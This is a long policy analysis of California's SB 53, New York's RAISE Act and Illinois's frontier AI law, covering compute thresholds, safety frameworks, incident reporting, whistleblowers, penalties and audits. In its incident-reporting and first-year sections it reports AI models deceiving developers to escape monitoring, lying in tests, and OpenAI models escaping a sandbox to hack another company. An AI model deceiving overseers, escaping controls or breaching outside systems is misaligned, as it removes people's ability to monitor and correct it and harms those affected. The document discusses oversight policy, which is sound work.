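If a gunman asks a chatbot for advice and then shoots people in a shopping center, the attack falls outside the definition no matter how many people he shoots. A gun is not one of the listed weapons, a human committed the crime, and the chatbot did not evade anyone's control.

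In the last case, an unsupervised AI agent hacks into a chain of warehouses and causes $200 million in damage. The conduct fits the second route, but the damage is only a fifth of what the law requires. Five such attacks on five unrelated companies would not meet the requirement either, since each would be a separate incident. The developer would still have to consider the attack when it next assessed the model, because it is fairly good evidence that the agent could do more damage.

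### The computing threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count of operations includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material changes by the developer.

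Engineers usually estimate the total with a simple formula. They multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens it learns from, a token being a word or part of a word, and then multiply by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Take a model with 1 trillion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

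This is 10% below the threshold, and the company could release the model without any duties under these laws. Suppose that it then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. The total reaches 1.05 × 10^26, and the improved version is a frontier model. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula then counts only the weights in use.)

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 73 million hours for the whole job. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $146 million. Few companies can spend that much on one model, although the price of computing keeps falling.

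In October 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected the other major laboratories to follow soon. The number of models is almost certainly higher now, but outsiders have trouble counting them because developers often keep the amount of computation used in training secret.

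It is harder to tell whether a company is covered when it fine-tunes a model that another company trained. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and if the computing Alibaba used for the original training counted toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer. Alibaba has not published how much computing it used, so Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it qualifies.

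Curl thinks the law seems to add the two companies' computing together. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. This most naturally means that Airbnb's own computing has to pass 10^26, which it would not. New York uses the same words. Illinois refers more loosely to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the requirement, so the argument for including Airbnb is a little stronger there.

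The narrower reading also has a drawback, because companies could build on open-weight models and offer products with near-frontier abilities while avoiding the law. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as companies that could do this. He proposes counting all the computing that went into a model but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would sensibly exempt Airbnb, but officials would have to decide what "substantial" means.

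### The revenue threshold

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. All their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a corporation can't avoid this classification by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

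Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a startup could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training one of the world's most capable models, and remain a smaller developer because it had not yet sold much. Smaller frontier developers have some duties but don't have to publish a full safety framework. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't become a large developer until the following January.

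An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million and extended some duties to foundation models below the computing threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's first version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, regardless of revenue, so it would have covered the startup in this example. But it counted a model as a frontier model only if its computing cost more than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, the law would have stopped covering models of the same size.

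### Models and developers that fall outside

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Releasing weights for download counts as deploying a model, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying." A large developer that releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore has the same duties as one that keeps its weights secret.

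The computing threshold can miss developers that get strong results from comparatively little computing, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek is known for doing. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models were not above the threshold in October 2025, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, had found them far easier to hijack or prompt into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

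James Zhang's 2026 master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites estimates that open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. By late 2026, the strongest open-weight models were a few months behind. In biology, the gap was already small in August 2025, when OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did about as well. Even DeepSeek's later models were below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model outside these laws could already roughly match a leading one on a test relevant to biological weapons.

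The laboratory trial with 153 novices showed that a high test score does not mean a model can help people build a weapon. But if an open-weight model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, its release cannot be undone.

Developers can also make a capable model with less computing through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher." Curl worries that companies will use this to avoid SB 53. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer, so it would keep its duties for the teacher. But it could sell the student without a separate safety report, and a company that distilled someone else's model might have no duties at all. The first version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to make, but legislators removed that provision. I think they should have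 kept it.

Specialized biology models are an even clearer gap in coverage. Some learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. A large one might have 40 billion weights and train on 10 trillion units of sequence, which by the same formula takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the threshold. Even with far more computing, it might not qualify, because it is hard to say that a model trained only on biological sequences has a broad data set and general output.

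These tools are probably of little use to a beginner, who would not know what to ask for or how to make the result. They matter more for trained scientists and for the risk of new weapons, which Anthropic's higher threshold is meant to address. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the three states copied it. Their laws partly cover the case in which a frontier model operates a biology tool for the user, since the frontier model may then materially contribute to the harm, but they place no duties on the tool's own developer.

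Both laws cover foreign developers but can be hard to enforce against them. SB 53 makes no exception for them, and New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A state can sue a company that sells to its residents and has an office or money in the United States, but it has much less power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that posts its weights online and has neither. California would also have to prove that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the evidence would be on the developer's own computers.

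The laws are designed to exclude most small firms and universities. New York exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. A firm that trains only models below 10^26 operations has no duties under California's SB 53, however dangerous one of those models may be. California does encourage frontier developers to report serious incidents with their smaller models. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers use a broader definition of catastrophic risk, which covers any foundation model regardless of the computing used to train it, but the employer must still be a frontier developer.

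### Simple thresholds or tests of capability?

A big advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can know before it starts training whether the law will apply. It can then plan and budget for compliance, and a small firm can see that it has no obligations. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, preferred computing thresholds combined with other measures to thresholds based on the developer alone. It also warned that any such number will become obsolete as training grows more efficient, distillation spreads, and developers get better results by letting a finished model do more computing on each question.

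The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This would cover a dangerous biology model or an efficient open-weight one, and exempt a huge model with no dangerous abilities. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it. Testing every model would include thousands of harmless ones, so the state might require tests only for those that seemed risky. It would then need some other way to pick them, and the amount of computing used would be an obvious candidate.

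Lawmakers also have no common measure of capability to write into law. Anterola and colleagues compared how three leading companies define dangerous cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm that would result. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

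Anterola and colleagues propose using expected harm as a shared unit. For each type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose there are normally 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so AI is responsible for $200 million of that. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. Restricted access lowers it, and open weights can raise it.

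This test fits the danger much better than a count of operations does, and would also capture the thousands of small frauds that SB 53 doesn't cover. But many of the numbers it needs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrations, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold. A legislature that enacted such a test today would let each developer choose the guesses that suited it.

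For now, it is better to use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and capability to decide what they should do about the results. SB 53 already works roughly like this, because it requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds. Its weakness is that it relies on a single computing cutoff to decide which developers are covered. States could keep that cutoff for general-purpose models, cover distilled models too, and add a lower cutoff for models trained on biological sequences, all without requiring tests of every model on the market.

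California can revise its definitions, but slowly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It has to consider federal and international thresholds (the European Union's is ten times lower than California's), and it should favor simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Those criteria make another computing threshold much more likely than a capability test.

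The department can only advise. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, so any change now needs a new law. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, supports the law's limited scope but argues that its value depends partly on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Some legislators already want to strengthen SB 53. Their bills include AB 1, introduced in December 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses in *RTFB*.

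## What must developers do under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. But developers decide for themselves how to test a model and how much danger is acceptable, and none of the three laws forbids releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon. California legislators passed such a ban in 2024, and the failure of that bill, SB 1047, to become law explains much about the laws that followed.

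### SB 1047, the bill that failed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

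Developers would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping a model's training and every copy under their control. Michigan Public (2024) called this a "kill switch." The shutdown would not have affected copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have needed a similar switch for their customers' models and would have had to keep records identifying those customers.

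The bill let the attorney general sue over a violation of its duties, many of which required only reasonable care. This was narrower than the liability news stories often described, which covered any harm a company's models caused. A court could consider how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors and how faithfully the developer had followed it. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages, including punitive damages.

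The bill divided the AI field. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi, eight other members of Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) gives the industry's general position, although some in Silicon Valley disagreed.

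Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might have to act alone. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting, and that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

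A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and misses small, specialized ones, so his first objection to the bill he had vetoed applies to this law too. The two differ much more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover, and a crude threshold does less harm if it triggers paperwork rather than a ban.

(An NPR page dated December 6, 2026, is a 2024 story about SB 1047. It does not report a new veto.)

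### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out what California should do instead. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy that June, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

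The experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify." Developers would continue their own safety work but would have to disclose enough of it for others to check. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the main recommendations as evidence-based policy, transparency, reporting of harmful events and thresholds that adapt over time. MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection.

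The report did not endorse a particular bill. It warned that evidence that AI contributes to CBRN risks from novices had grown in the three months since the draft. *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes this passage. Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report's recommendations in SB 53.

### Three laws in ten months

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, also backed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that AI companies had fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Some of the industry also supported the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, though it said it would prefer a federal law, and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

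New York legislators passed their first version of the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported that the bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the developer determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Hochul at first wanted to replace almost all of it with California's text. She and the legislators settled on California's law with some stricter additions, but without the ban on release. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

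OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law Hochul signed. But a month earlier, a political fund called Leading the Future had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. The fund's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Illinois acted much faster once Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first amendment to SB 315 on May 11, 2026. The bill had sat in the Senate for over a year under the placeholder title "BUSINESS-TECH," according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate passed it on May 21 by 52 votes to 5, and the House followed on May 27 by 110 to 0. The Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors. Edly-Allen described the law as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs," according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s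 landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) presented it to their voters without criticism. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 and said it was needed because politicians in Washington were "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported.

### Writing the framework

Suppose a San Francisco company earned $2 billion last year and plans to release a new frontier model in March 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force. It must already have a frontier AI framework on its website.

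The three laws list the same ten topics for the framework, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's version. The company must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. It must also cover its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents and the risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of making a material change.

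The laws set the topics a developer must address but let it decide what to promise on each. It could promise to have 20 outside experts test whether each model can help with biological weapons, or to run a multiple-choice quiz. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a developer only has to describe its policy on outside testing, not hire a tester.

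Once a company publishes its framework, it must keep the promises in it, and breaking one violates the law even if nobody gets hurt. This is the strongest part of the three laws, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. A prosecutor could easily show that a company broke a promise to run a trial with 100 novices before every release, but would find it much harder to show that a company failed to take "appropriate measures."

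The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment to the state's law, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it only to describe how it "approaches" them. A developer will probably write one framework for the whole country, so New York's wording could improve what readers in California see.

The rule on changes is weaker. It seems to allow a company to loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material. The laws provide no test for settling disagreements such as the one over whether Anthropic had clarified or weakened its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

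### Testing for weapons capability

Next, the company must assess whether its new model's capabilities reach the thresholds the company has set. It must review the results and the safeguards when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company.

None of the laws requires a specific test. The company can choose a benchmark, a panel of experts or a randomized trial, and these methods can produce very different results for the same model. It doesn't have to test the model without its safety filters, although that would show what someone who stole the weights could do. It also doesn't have to keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, as SB 1047 would have required.

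Suppose the tests go badly, and the company concludes that its model could help a trained biologist make a known weapon. It may still release the model. If its framework says that such a model needs strong filters, it must add them. If the framework says that the company will hold the model back, a release would break the law. But that limit comes from the company, which can change it. **No enacted state law sets a capability that a model may not have.**

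New York and Illinois forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has registered and paid a fee. The registration form covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not what the model can do.

SB 53 leaves a company's existing legal duties in place, so victims of an attack could try to sue under ordinary negligence law. The act itself would give them little extra help, because it "does not impose any new liability" for harm that AI systems cause, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

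### The transparency report

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. It doesn't have to wait for approval or for an official to read the report. Most large developers already publish a system card, and the laws let them put the required information there.

Every frontier developer, large or small, has to provide seven items:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
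- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

These items reveal almost nothing about weapons. A smaller frontier developer could satisfy the rule without mentioning that its model knows any biology.

Our San Francisco company is a large developer, so it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois wants these summaries in a machine-readable format so that they are easier to compare and check.

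Under these laws, even a limited release counts as deployment if the developer makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois also exempts access for research on the model. If the company gave its model only to 40 banks so that they could look for flaws in their own software, it would probably still have to publish a report.

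The company may black out trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It has to explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is necessary for safety, but readers will learn less about the most important tests than about any others. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

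The company also must not make materially false or misleading public statements, in these documents or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For example, if its tests showed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and an executive told a conference that it could not, the company would be in violation unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

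### Models that only the company uses

Before developers sell a new model, they usually use it themselves, for example to write code. The public can't see these models, but someone might steal one, and a model with access to the company's own systems might get around the controls on it.

All three laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the company can pick a different schedule if it is reasonable. In New York, the state's new AI office has to agree to a different schedule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets the Illinois law as also requiring the state's agreement.

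The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws. This should make companies franker, and a few officials may learn about a dangerous model months before its release. But the officials get only a summary, and only of the assessments the company chose to carry out.

### Reporting critical safety incidents

Suppose that something goes wrong after the release. The company has to report four kinds of event:

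- Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The company loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A developer that has written those reports has little reason to wait another 12 days before reporting to California. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

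Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that someone has already been harmed, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to give early warning. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. An escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when its models reached another company's systems, would not count as a reportable loss of control unless it physically hurt someone. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours in both cases if the event had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

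Developers also do not have to report attempted misuse that causes no harm. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener gives "model-enabled CBRN threats" as an example of a reportable incident, but the law's definition requires harm. It would not have obliged Anthropic to tell the state when it blocked scientists whose use of Claude might have supported biological weapons development, as long as no harm followed. A report of such an attempt is probably the most useful one a company could make to a state that wants to prevent an attack.

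Deception by a model is the only type of incident that developers must report before anyone is harmed. Wiener's office calls this requirement a world first and gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its controls are working. Lies in tests designed to provoke deception are exempt, which is sensible because otherwise companies would have to report themselves for testing for it.

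Each law has a procedure for recognizing an equivalent federal rule, so a state could eventually accept a federal report instead. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will recognize only a federal system that also requires outside audits.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Because the laws rely heavily on companies' own reports, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a report is wrong. SB 53 bars every frontier developer from punishing a covered employee who reports a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, not proof. The law also bans contracts that forbid such reports.

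Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

If the company fires the employee, California law makes it easier for the employee to win a lawsuit. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

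The main limit on SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a salesperson who learns that a customer is asking about pathogens probably does not, nor does an outside tester on a contract. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but a company can create a grave danger without breaking SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered all of a developer's employees and some contractors and unpaid advisers.

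SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper.

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's whistleblower rules and added the state's emergency management agency to those who can receive employees' reports. It left out California's special rule on proof, but it amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover reports about the new law. New York's RAISE Act is otherwise slightly stricter than California's law, but it has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general labor law.

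### The three laws compared

In December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
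| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports go to | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

From January 2027, Illinois will require a large developer to summarize the assessments it made under its framework, but it won't require the developer to have a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one.

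### Is disclosure enough?

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. For example, a 2024 ban on any model that scored higher than expert virologists on a practical test would have covered the leading models by 2025, although such models made no detectable difference on the main measure in that year's laboratory trial. A rule that requires companies to publish and explain their results doesn't go out of date so quickly.

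Critics can reply that the laws require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. A company that already had a framework and published system cards in 2025 had to change very little to meet the main duties. People may also assume that the state has approved a published framework, which would be another form of the false security that worried Newsom.

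This criticism is right about the level of safety the laws demand, but it overlooks what happens when a company wants to do less. Anthropic itself argued that competition gives developers a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A voluntary promise is easy to drop when a rival releases a better model. Under these laws, a large developer must keep making promises, and if it weakens them, it must explain the change publicly. The incident reports, the summaries about internal use and the protection for employees also go beyond publishing documents that companies had mostly written already. The laws are therefore better at stopping companies from cutting back on safety than at making the best ones safer.

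Anthropic wanted lawmakers to build on SB 53. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators should be able to update the rules. New York uses the same threshold as California but has gone furthest on the other two points. Its new office can write regulations and consider extra reporting requirements, including more information after an incident. The office could use that power to require fuller results from weapons tests, but probably not to stop a model's release.

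## Who checks compliance, and what has the first year shown?

State attorneys general enforce the three frontier laws and can seek at most $1 million for a first violation. No outsider has to check a developer's safety work until 2028, when Illinois starts requiring yearly audits. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company, and a state official said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

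### Penalties

California, New York and Illinois all cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The maximum rises to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois but stays at $1 million in California. An earlier version of California's SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but legislators lowered the maximum before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

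These are small sums for the companies involved. The San Francisco company imagined earlier, with $2 billion in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million in less than four and a half hours. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing would have been $10 million. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, though, so a company that broke the same promise for ten models might face ten penalties. A lawsuit could also expose internal documents and worry customers, which may deter a large developer more than the fine does.

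Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Illinois act "does not create a private right of action," according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, and the California and New York acts don't let the public sue a developer for breaking its safety duties either. The main exception is in California, where employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger.

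### When the developer wrote the rule

A large developer can violate these laws by failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. It is easy to prove that a document is missing, but to show that a company broke its framework, the attorney general has to establish what the company's words meant.

A dispute of this kind arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high risk" level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it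 without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous." It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model, which described a narrower set of cases that required the safeguards. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

OpenAI may well have meant what it later said it meant. But a framework doesn't restrict a company much if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favor on the day it releases a model. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for frameworks would give developers a good reason to write them clearly.

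### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before this duty begins, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. For example, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty starts that April.

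The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. It must not have a financial interest in the developer. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may go easy on a client to be hired again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they at least have detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop.

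The developer has to give the auditor all the materials needed for the work, and the auditor has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor then checks two things:

- whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which includes keeping the promises in its own framework
- whether its internal controls work, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power

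Suppose the San Francisco company has promised that 20 outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can look at the contracts and test records. If only 12 experts took part, the auditor must explain the deviation in the report and recommend improvements. If all 20 took part and concluded that the model was dangerous, the company can still pass if it then followed its framework.

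So the audit doesn't show the public whether a model is safe, and a company with weak promises can look good because they are easier to keep. The audit is still useful, because an auditor with access to the records could examine a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex far better than a watchdog group reading public documents.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can redact the same kinds of information as in a transparency report. DLA Piper points out that the state also gets the redacted version, and that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full one. The developer has to keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

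### California prepares for auditors

California has no audit requirement for frontier developers, but in September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy auditors.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, takes effect in January 2027. The California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. It provides for independent verification organizations with the appropriate expertise to assess AI systems and models. According to CIO Dive, these organizations will check whether a system complies with state law.

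An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on existing law, plus advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to a California Assembly analysis. The advanced standards would have let a careful developer prove that it was doing more than its competitors.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an early version as setting minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute. If legislators later want to require audits of frontier developers, they would not have to write separate rules for the auditors. Until they require audits, developers can decline them, including any developers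 that are hiding problems.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. A new law there tells state officials to study whether a system of verification organizations would be feasible.

### Three laws or one standard?

Companies and their lawyers complain that each new state law adds to the burden. Levi and colleagues call the state laws "an emerging patchwork." From January 2027, a developer will have to report a single serious incident to four offices in three states, and three attorneys general could interpret the same words differently. Even specialists can lose track of the rules. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still gave New York's thresholds as 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, which the state had replaced by amendment that March.

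The laws are similar enough to answer much of this complaint. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois act uses "the same core regulatory template" as the other two, and that Illinois reserved AI regulation to the state, so its cities can't write their own rules. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

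CSIS warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. If ten more states each adopted their own definition of a catastrophe, a single framework might no longer satisfy them all. For now, the extra work is mostly forms and fees, and most of it falls on large developers.

### SB 53's first year

The biggest developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the existence of these frameworks is weak evidence of the law's effect. The companies have also been changing them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them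 with a justification.

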